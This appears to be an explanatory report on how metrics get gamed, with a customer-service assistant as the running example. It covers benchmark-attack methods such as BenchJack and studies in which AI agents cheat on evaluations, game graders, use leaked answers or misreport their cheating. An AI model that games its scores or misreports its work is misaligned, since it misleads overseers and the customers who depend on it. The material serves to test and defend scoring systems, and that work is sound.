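*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the multitask result to the rewards that developers give AI systems. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the car for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. A strong reward for arriving quickly may make the car worse at accommodating them.

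They also describe how people, unlike robots, respond to norms that their contracts leave out. If a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path, she will walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that if she broke one she would lose money or her reputation, or at least be embarrassed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. A language model is less different from a person, because it picks up many human norms from the text it learns from. Even so, testers can't assume that a model will avoid a shortcut that an employee would be ashamed to take.

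### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multitask result to forecast how AI systems will behave. Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for gaming by a model. Wang and Huang describe a model's work as a list of qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. The model, or whoever controls it, has limited effort to divide among all these qualities.

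Each quality has a true weight *w*, which is how much the company cares about it, and a reward weight *r*, which is how strongly it moves the score. An unmeasured quality has a reward weight of zero. The symbol λ, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how far the agent follows the score instead of the company's real goal. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if each quality had the effective weight *λr + (1 − λ)w*. Dividing this by the true weight gives their distortion index *D*:

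*D = λr/w + (1 − λ)* for a measured quality

*D = 1 − λ* for an unmeasured quality

An index above 1 predicts too much effort, and an index below 1 predicts too little. This comparison makes sense only if the two sets of weights are on the same scale, for instance if each set adds up to 1.

In the running example, the agent is the vendor, whose engineers have 100 hours to spend on improving the assistant. The company cares most about accuracy, but the score depends mainly on the resolution rate. Accuracy affects the score only when a customer notices a mistake and gives a low rating. Losses that customers discover later do not affect it. The vendor's λ is 0.6. All figures are illustrative.

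| Quality | True weight *w* | Reward weight *r* | Index *D* | Ideal hours | Predicted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 30.0 | 69.1 |
| Speed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 14.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 53.3 | 14.5 |
| Customers' later losses avoided | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 1.9 |

The example assumes that each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so each additional hour adds less than the one before. The best plan divides the hours so that the last hour spent on each quality adds the same amount to the weighted total, which means dividing them in proportion to the squares of the weights. The true weights squared are 0.09, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.30, so resolution should get 0.09/0.30 of the time, or 30 hours. The vendor does the same calculation with its effective weights, which are 0.48, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.08.

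The score is the sum of the four qualities, each multiplied by its reward weight. It is 4.56 under the ideal plan and 6.51 under the vendor's plan, a rise of about 43%. True value is the same sum with the true weights, and it falls from 5.48 to 4.67, or about 15%. Anyone who read only the score would conclude that the vendor's plan is much better than the one the company would have chosen itself.

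The result depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.3, the score is 27% above its value under the ideal plan and true value is only 4% below. If λ is 0.9, the score is 48% above and true value is 28% below. Over this range, most of the gain in the score comes while λ is still low, before most of the loss in true value.

A company has to estimate these quantities before it can use the index. Wang and Huang suggest asking experts or users for the true weights. To estimate the reward weights, the company can change one quality at a time and see how the score changes, for example by putting a wrong date into an otherwise unchanged answer. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. For a vendor, this could mean comparing the months before and after the bonus began. The comparison is harder for a model, because the company has to record what the model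 does when the model has no sign that anyone is evaluating it.

### Where the index misleads

Wang and Huang claim that, if every quality responds to effort in the same way, a quality with a higher index gets more effort. The example shows that this is wrong unless the true weights are equal. Speed has the highest index but gets far fewer hours than resolution, and exactly as many as accuracy, whose index is only a quarter as high. In this example, the index does correctly rank the qualities by the ratio of their actual hours to their ideal hours. Speed gets more than four times its ideal hours, resolution a little over twice, accuracy about a quarter and later losses about a seventh. The index value that separates too much effort from too little is about 1.05 here, not exactly 1, because the vendor's hours are limited and a large increase for one quality has to come from the others.

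Every unmeasured quality gets the same index, which is a bigger problem for anyone searching for blind spots. If the company added the protection of customers' personal details and the politeness of goodbye messages to its list but measured neither, both would score 0.4. The company could use the index to predict that the vendor would neglect both, but not to decide which one to worry about. The true weights can help, but the company has to estimate them from other evidence, and it cannot weight a quality that nobody has thought of.

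The formula also covers only neglect. In the model, the worst an agent can do is spend no effort on a quality, but real gaming often does damage. An assistant that falsely tells a customer that an employee has taken over his case gains a resolved chat, but leaves him worse off than if it had admitted it couldn't help. Wang and Huang discuss agents that put effort into weakening the evaluation itself. They conjecture, with a partial proof, that this starts above some level of capability. A tester is more likely to find harmful moves by asking what the easiest way to gain a point is.

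The opposite error is also possible because, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, the effort an agent spends on measured qualities can improve related unmeasured ones. If accurate answers prevent most later losses, rewarding accuracy will protect customers from those losses even if nobody counts them.

One overall score for each conversation, given by a judge who considers everything, can control several dimensions of quality if it tracks true value. Wang and Huang disagree, arguing that a single number can control only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge. But suppose the judge's score combines all four qualities with weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Every index is then 1, and a vendor that pursues the score will choose the ideal plan. The vendor's incentives depend on which qualities move the score and by how much, not on how many numbers the judge reports. Wang and Huang are right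 that a single number hides a lot, since a manager who sees it fall can't tell which quality got worse. It is also hard to find a judge who notices losses that customers discover weeks later.

Wang and Huang's warning about tools applies to the decision to grant refund power. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, which is whether the assistant uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the assistant looked up the right booking before it paid a refund. Three tools form three pairs, and ten form 45. If the evaluation budget grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of these qualities that is measured shrinks towards zero. This count does not prove Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit, because many of the new qualities may hardly matter. But a company that adds a refund tool should expect its old dashboard to cover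 less of what the assistant does.

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, so the index is not an established law. They do propose a good experiment, which is to give the same model more tools and test whether the qualities its score doesn't measure get worse. For now, the main use of the index is to make a company write down what it values next to what its score rewards.

### When a proxy can be hacked

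The index is meant to predict how far an agent will depart from what the company wants. A more basic question is whether a higher score could ever go with a worse result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when this can happen by comparing policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. The vendor's plan and the ideal plan in the example above are such a pair.

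"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it never ranks one cleaning plan above another that the owner prefers. A proxy can therefore leave something out safely only if the omitted part is never important enough to outweigh a difference that the proxy measures.

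This safety disappears once the system can adjust its behaviour in small steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are possible, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. Roughly, if two policies tie on the proxy but one is truly worse, a tiny change can usually make the worse one score higher. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't remove the problem.

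Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is trivial or no training process would find the pair. The definition also counts policies that do a lot of good but score badly, such as the paper's example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Almost every real metric is hackable in this sense, so the label alone is not a reason to reject one. Experiments are needed to estimate how likely a reversal is under a given amount of pressure.

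The definition is more useful for a short list of options, because a proxy can be both informative and unhackable when the number of policies is finite. If the customer-service company is choosing among six versions of its assistant, it has only 15 pairs to compare. Experienced staff can judge a sample of each version's conversations, and the testers can check whether the dashboard reverses the staff's ranking of any pair. If it doesn't, the company can reasonably use the dashboard to choose among those six, subject to sampling error. The testers have to repeat the check when the vendor builds another version.

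Testers can look for likely reversals by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows decisions, events and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Everitt and others that uses such diagrams to study AI agents' incentives. For the vendor, one path runs from the decision to end chats sooner, through customers who give up, to the resolution rate and the bonus, without any problem being solved. Any path that reaches the reward without passing through the outcome could be gamed. The diagram doesn't show how strong each path is, so the testers still need their cost estimates.

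### English hospitals under targets

The British government's hospital targets show what people did when a metric had serious consequences. From 2001, the government published a star rating for every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS), a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

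The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were using these departments. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

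Staff had also found easy ways to gain points. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of ambulance services, investigators found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The services also defined "life-threatening" differently, and put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in that category. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Someone could have predicted much of this by asking when the clock starts and who decides what counts as an emergency or a bed.

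In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher. This is a clear example of the multitask problem, since new and returning patients needed the same doctors. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a review of NHS policy, describes a similar effect on waiting lists. Research found little increase in overall hospital activity, and hospitals were treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs.

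The targets seem to have produced some real improvement as well as false numbers. Patient surveys offer a check on the four-hour target. In the 2002/03 survey, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and two years later 77% did, though the official figure by then was 96%. The writer Nicholas Timmins, in a passage quoted by the London School of Economics, where Bevan worked, had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by focusing managers on waiting times. Bevan and Hood were more cautious. They thought nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures or measured what got worse elsewhere.

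Bevan and Hood also explain why a tester shouldn't assume that everyone will respond the same way. Some organisations voluntarily report their own failures. Others, the "honest triers", don't volunteer bad news but don't manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. A few people, the "rational maniacs", reject the goals altogether and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They suspect that the share grew as honest organisations saw that honesty put them at a disadvantage. In Wang and Huang's terms, λ can rise after the metric starts to matter, so a company's estimate from a quiet trial may be too low.

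How a target is set also affects behaviour. A fixed threshold rewards organisations for moving cases just past it, and gives those far above it a reason to relax. At the customer-service company, the temptation to reclassify a few chats is strongest in a week when the figure is 69%, just below the target. If the company instead raises the target whenever the vendor beats it, the vendor has a reason to hold back. Soviet factory directors faced the same incentive, and Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105% but never by 125%.

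### Scores for using AI

In a recent example from Amazon, the metric did not officially decide anything. The company set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. In 2026 it also began showing on internal leaderboards how many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) employees used. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a *Financial Times* report that some employees responded by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks. This raises the count with almost no effort from the employee, but it wastes computing power.

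Amazon said it would not use token counts to evaluate individual employees, but one employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at them anyway. In *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, Maruccia says the report relied on three employees, so it is good evidence that the practice existed but poor evidence of how common it was. He also claims that Amazon was encouraging staff to inflate the figures, but the employees he quotes describe pressure to use the tools and competition among colleagues, not encouragement to inflate usage.

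This case suggests that testers should include informal rewards when they list who gains from a metric. They should ask employees what they believe the metric affects, since employees who think their manager reads a leaderboard may act on that belief whatever the official policy. Amazon has since issued guidelines stating that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*.

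## Attacking the scoring machinery

The easiest way to raise a score may be to skip the work. Before testers measure how well the customer-service dashboard holds up under pressure, they should try to get good numbers from it with an assistant that helps nobody. If they succeed, good numbers are no evidence that an assistant does its job.

Most research on this kind of attack concerns benchmarks for AI agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an automatic scorer, and an agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent that can run code can find solutions the evaluator didn't intend in many new ways. Some of these involve the scorer, which often runs on the same machine as the agent.

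### The trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what the scored agent can influence from what the scorer can safely rely on. The agent's work has to cross this boundary for the scorer to judge it. The score can become unreliable when the scorer treats something from the agent's side as if it came from the scorer's own side.

Suppose the assistant ends each chat by choosing a label, such as "question answered" or "passed to an employee", and the dashboard uses these labels to count transfers. The assistant then supplies some of the data used to score it. Labelling a transferred chat "question answered" would raise the resolution rate by the same amount whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

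*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) reviews reported cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorts the underlying flaws into eight classes. The right-hand column below gives invented equivalents at the customer-service company.

| Flaw in a benchmark | Equivalent at the company |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can change what the scorer uses | The assistant can edit the case records behind the dashboard |
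| The agent can reach the correct answers | The assistant can read the reviewers' notes on its test cases |
| The scorer runs code that the agent supplied | The reporting software executes a formula that someone typed into a chat |
| An AI judge can mistake part of an answer for instructions | The detector treats a remark in a chat as guidance on how to classify it |
| The scorer looks for matching words, not a correct answer | Any chat that contains the word "cancelled" counts as a completed cancellation |
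| The scoring rule has a gap, so work can pass without a check of its substance | A chat that ends in silence counts as resolved |
| The scorer accepts reports that the agent could have written or altered | The assistant's own label decides whether a transfer took place |
| The agent has permissions that its task does not require | The assistant can change the times recorded for its messages |

The flaws can combine. Unnecessary permissions rarely produce a false score on their own, but they can make a small weakness elsewhere much more serious.

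### How BenchJack works

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. In the first stage, the coding agent maps the evaluator by finding the scripts that start an evaluation, the scoring code, the task files and the environment in which the tested agent works. It marks every place where the tested agent's output reaches the scorer, and lists all the tasks so that it can later record which ones a flaw affects.

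In the second stage, it scans for flaws by comparing this map with the eight classes. Standard code-checking tools can find some flaws, such as a scorer that runs text from the agent. They are much less useful for gaps in the scoring logic, which the coding agent has to find by reading the code and the tasks. It records the location and severity of each flaw.

In the third stage, it builds, runs and improves a demonstration that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. To count as a legitimate run, the demonstration must start the benchmark in the official way with a default or minimal agent, and use only information that a model could see and actions that it could take during the evaluation. Without these conditions, an auditor could raise the score by editing the results file from outside, which would not show that a model could game the benchmark.

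A working demonstration also settles arguments about whether a suspected flaw matters, because it's easy to check that the official scorer gave full marks to a run that solved nothing.

Testers should attack a dashboard twice, once with only the assistant's access and once with the vendor's. The company is judging its vendor as well as the assistant, and the vendor's engineers can change things that the assistant can't, perhaps including the reporting software.

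### Many small flaws and a few large ones

Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks, covering work such as repairing software, navigating websites and using a desktop computer. On nine of them, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which contains several kinds of task. BenchJack's demonstration worked on every task of one kind, but on less than 90% of tasks overall.

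BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws that let an agent run code inside the scorer, and gaps in the scoring logic, were common but usually had to be exploited case by case. Shared environments were less common but tended to expose every task at once. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was a shared environment, a scorer that accepted reports the agent could alter, or both.

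The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how easy a score is to fake. Suppose the company's testers find 30 defects that each affect 1% of chats, along with one label that the assistant controls in every chat. If the vendor fixed the 30 defects, it could truthfully report fixing 97% of the problems, but the resolution rate would be as easy to raise as before. A better report would give the share of cases each flaw could change and the access needed to exploit it.

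For an earlier audit by hand, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a checklist for agent benchmarks. According to Wang and colleagues, the audit found that flaws could inflate performance estimates by up to 100%. In his summary of the work, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang writes that seven of ten benchmarks contained shortcuts or impossible tasks and eight failed to disclose known issues.

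### Why one patch is not enough

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the attack that had broken it. Almost all of the patches cut the original attack's success rate to near zero. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks, they found that only four patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Others, including those for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using), left the benchmark highly vulnerable.

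Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The benchmarks that held up tended to keep the agent away from the scorer and to read the agent's output in a strict format. In the weaker designs, the agent and the scorer might run in the same process, and patching one route of attack left many others open.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, the hackable share had fallen from near 100% to below 10%, and it reached zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. This is encouraging, but they picked these four because they had done well after the first patch, so it's not surprising that they kept improving. The attacker and the repairer both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a different attacker might still find hacks on the benchmarks where this one found none.

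Some further evidence suggests that isolation helps. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites a project that ran the cycle of attack and repair with the scorer in an isolated environment. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. The project combined isolation with repeated repairs, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

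Hao Wang, the computer scientist who led the BenchJack study, blames the lack of a design stage. In Buntz (2026), *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, he says that traditional software projects had an explicit place for design and that many agent benchmarks skip it.

For the customer-service company, isolation would mean copying every chat to a store that neither the assistant nor the vendor can edit. The dashboard would take its transfer data from the system that connects customers to employees, not from the assistant's label. The company should decide on this setup before it signs the vendor's contract, because changing it later could mean rebuilding the reports and renegotiating the bonus. Isolation would not fix a bad counting rule, though, such as one that counts chats ending in silence as resolved.

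### Is a possible exploit a frequent one?

BenchJack shows what an attacker can do when told to look for flaws, but an ordinary agent might never look for them. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with tools exploit flaws. Two Claude models did so in none of their runs, and the highest rate for any model was 13.9%.

Benchmarks can also look much more reliable on real submissions than under attack. Rajan examined 1,344 submissions by five leading models that had passed the tests of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. However, Rajan calls this a lower bound and notes that another method, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two studies used different models, runs and confirmation rules, so much of the gap may come from what each counted as wrong.

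So the objection is right that testers should report what an attacker can do separately from how often agents do it. But agents do game scores without being asked. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the logs of its own past evaluations and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the grader. Human reviewers confirmed the cases it reported. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so the evaluations were not designed to tempt agents into cheating.

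The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations. All five tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 14%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A company therefore can't rely on an assistant to report its own gaming. AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes results, which can keep attempts to cheat from producing false scores. It says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected its published scores.

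Cheating rates are higher when researchers plant an opportunity. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments that implied honest work, such as a test of skill for a manager. Most of the environments contained a clue to a forbidden shortcut, and an agent counted as cheating only if it used the shortcut. Averaged across ten categories, the rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

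An agent's cheating rate in one kind of work was a poor guide to its rate in another. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in five categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research episodes. Telling the agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. These rates describe how agents respond to planted opportunities, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent would cheat in a customer-service chat. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low rate shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

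*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on the same 97 tasks, the number of attempts judged to be gamed ranged from 10 for one model to 49 for another. Of the second model's 21 assessed passes, 10 were gamed. It also gamed 22 tasks that it failed, so a low score does not show that a model worked honestly.

Agents may also put considerable effort into studying the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

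An exploit that is rare now may also become more common. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory that carried over between games and a way to find the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover and use the shortcut, and a model that had used it once was much more likely to use it again. A test of one or two games could have missed this. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) adds that a benchmark flaw can start out harmless and become exploitable as agents improve. If the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, the company should attack its dashboard again, even if the dashboard hasn't changed.

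### Training on flawed tests

A flawed scorer can do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because its scores help shape the model. Developers often train models to write software using a reward environment, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The model tries to fix a fault and gets a reward if its patch passes the tests. If the tests accept a wrong patch, the training rewards the wrong behaviour.

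Rajan published an audit of such environments in June 2026 and has since revised it. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the description of the fault, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. For each task, it then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

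Before counting a patch that passed the tests as an exploit, Rajan compared its text with the correct patch, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently. The first version of the audit lacked these checks and reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch. In three of those, every patch that passed was the correct fix, so the count fell to 11 (22.4%).

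| Attacker and test | Share of the 49 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, any difference from the correct patch | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, difference on an input that the task describes | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, any difference (mean of three runs) | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, difference on an input that the task describes | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the correct patch, any difference | 32.0% |

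The same 49 sets of tests do much worse against a stronger attacker, so a rate means little unless the attacker is named. The stricter rows matter too, because a patch can differ from the official one and still be a reasonable fix. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects, so the figures may not hold for the other ten.

Rajan then looked for wrong patches in data that developers had already used for training. In a sample of 873 recorded solutions that had passed their tests, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless. A model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. Some of the wrong fixes worked only for the exact cases in the tests. No person labelled these patches, which is a weakness in an audit of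 automated judgement. The audit still partly answers the objection about frequency, because these patches entered a training set without anyone attacking the tests. Rajan makes no claim about whether they made the resulting model worse.

Repairs were also unreliable. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch. In one run, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but Rajan ran the tests and found that they had repaired only one. Anyone who repairs a scorer should run it on good work as well as on the attack, because a resolution rule that rejects every chat would stop all gaming but be useless.

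An attacking agent failed to fool the graders on any of the 61 scientific tasks it finished. Rajan then took correct results from 40 tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. In five tasks, the grader accepted results it should have rejected. Damaging correct answers reveals which parts of the work a grader doesn't check, including gaps that an attacker looking for shortcuts can miss.

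### Attacking the refund dashboard

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into a 30-question checklist for designers to use before releasing a benchmark. One test is to run an agent that gives only empty responses. If the agent scores above zero on a task, that task's scoring logic has a gap. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, the earlier list by Zhu and colleagues, includes checks for whether a scorer handles negation and answers that list every possibility. The customer-service company can run similar tests in a copy of its chat system, with testers playing the customers.

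| Test | What the testers do | Result if the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answers | Have the assistant send blank replies | No case counts as resolved |
| Closed without help | Have the assistant say politely that everything is settled and end the chat | No case counts as resolved |
| One answer for everyone | Send every customer the same long list of company policies | A case counts as resolved only if the list solved the problem |
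| Negation | Have the assistant write that it has not cancelled a booking | The software does not record a cancellation |
| Remarks to the detector | Add a comment to a harmful chat that describes it as harmless | The detector still flags the chat |
| Broken chats | Interrupt some chats halfway | They stay in the total as unresolved |
| Wrong label | Have the assistant label a transfer as an answered question | The dashboard still shows a transfer |
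| Damaged copies | Take a well-handled case and change the date or the amount of money | The case no longer counts as handled correctly |

The company's current rule fails the first two tests because it counts a case as resolved when the customer gives up. Blank replies can arrive within seconds, so they would also meet the response-time target. The count of serious incidents might stay low too, because few customers would report anything before the week ended.

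To see how much this matters, the company needs to know how often customers give up when they get no help. It should not test this by sending blank replies to real customers, but it may have records of an outage. Suppose that during one outage 500 customers received no useful answer, and 300 of them neither reached an employee nor wrote again within three days. The rule would have counted those 300 cases, or 60%, as resolved.

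If *S* is the share of problems that the assistant really solves, and *E* is the share of unsolved cases that count as resolved anyway, the displayed rate *R* is

*R = S + (1 − S) × E*, which gives *S = (R − E) / (1 − E)*

This assumes that every solved case counts as resolved. With *R* at the 70% target and *E* at 60%, *S* is 25%. *S* would be 50% if *E* were 40%, and 62.5% if *E* were 20%. The company can't treat 25% as an estimate of the assistant's real performance, because customers who receive a plausible wrong answer may give up more or less often than those who receive a blank one. But meeting the 70% target does not show that the assistant solves most of the problems it receives.

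The testers should also check that the safeguards run at all. Wang and colleagues ask whether the program calls its validation functions or merely defines them. At the company, a daily count of the items entering and leaving each step would show whether the detector and the review team are processing them.

The checklist also includes asking, for each input the scorer reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it. The testers should ask this about the planned refund system before the company lets the assistant issue refunds. Suppose the assistant will choose a reason for each refund, and the review team will examine only refunds marked as error corrections, not those marked as goodwill. The assistant would then control which of its refunds the team examined. The company could instead have the payment system select refunds for review at random, regardless of the stated reason.

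## Measuring how much optimisation a metric can bear

A scorer can withstand every attack in the previous section and still mislead a company that optimises hard for its scores. Suppose the customer-service vendor adds a ranker, a second model trained on past chats to predict whether a reply will lead to a resolved case. The assistant writes several replies to each message and sends the one the ranker rates highest. Nobody alters a record or sends a blank reply, and at first customers get better answers. But some of the past cases were marked "resolved" when the customer had given up, so the ranker also favours replies that make people stop writing. As the assistant writes more replies to each message, the ranker will pick one of these more often.

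Researchers call it overoptimisation when a metric's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. Since Skalse and colleagues showed that almost every real metric is hackable in principle, a company needs to know how far it can optimise its own metric before this happens.

### Raising the pressure in steps

The testers first choose a reference judgement. At the company, experienced staff read the whole case without seeing the ranker's score and decide whether the reply would solve the customer's problem. The testers then choose one way to vary the optimisation pressure, in this case the number of replies the ranker can choose from, and keep everything else fixed. They run the same 600 past messages at each setting and record the ranker's score and the staff's judgement. All figures are illustrative.

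| Replies to choose from | Resolution rate the ranker predicts | Problems solved, according to staff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| 4 | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| 16 | 73% | 61% | 12 points |
| 64 | 77% | 56% | 21 points |
| 256 | 80% | 49% | 31 points |

The predicted rate passes the 70% target and keeps rising. The staff's figure peaks at around 16 replies and ends lower than without any selection. Each of the staff's figures could be off by about four points either way, so the fall from 61% to 56% may be due to chance, but the fall to 49% almost certainly isn't. The testers should judge a fresh set of messages at 16 replies before they rely on the 61%, because the highest of several noisy figures is usually a little too high.

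The last column is the proxy gap, the proxy's value minus the reference value. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that this subtraction makes sense only when both values are on the same scale, and suggests also subtracting the gap that existed at the start. The ranker's gap was already 7 points before it selected anything, so choosing among 256 replies added 24 of the 31 points.

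The testers can't find the turning point from the ranker's figures alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small neural network to show that the same rise in scores can accompany quite different changes in correctness. Audits show how correctness changed, but only for the kinds of cases they cover.

### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

In best-of-n selection, testers draw *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The method suits this kind of test because they can raise *n* without retraining the model.

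To compare levels of pressure, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. If *π₀(y)* is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *π(y)* is the probability after the change, then

*KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]*

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers that the changed model gives. If a model now always gives an answer it used to give one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

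The usual estimate for best-of-n is

*KL = log n − (n − 1)/n*

We can derive it from *u*, the fraction of all possible answers that score below the chosen one. Without selection, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* answers, *u* has probability density *nuⁿ⁻¹*, and the average logarithm of that density is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The estimate is exact if answers never tie and no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is an upper bound. For example, an assistant with only two possible replies, both equally likely, can never move further than log 2, or about 0.69, but the estimate is about 5 when *n* is 400.

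### The curve from 2022

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised answers against these proxies. For best-of-n, the reference score *R* followed a simple curve:

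*R = d(α − βd)*, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence

The coefficient *α* describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and *β* describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at *d = α/(2β)*. The table below uses illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.35. The last column gives the average winning proxy score in standard deviations, assuming the proxy's scores are normally distributed.

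| *n* | *d* | Reference score *R* | Winning proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.23 | 0.49 | 3.0 |

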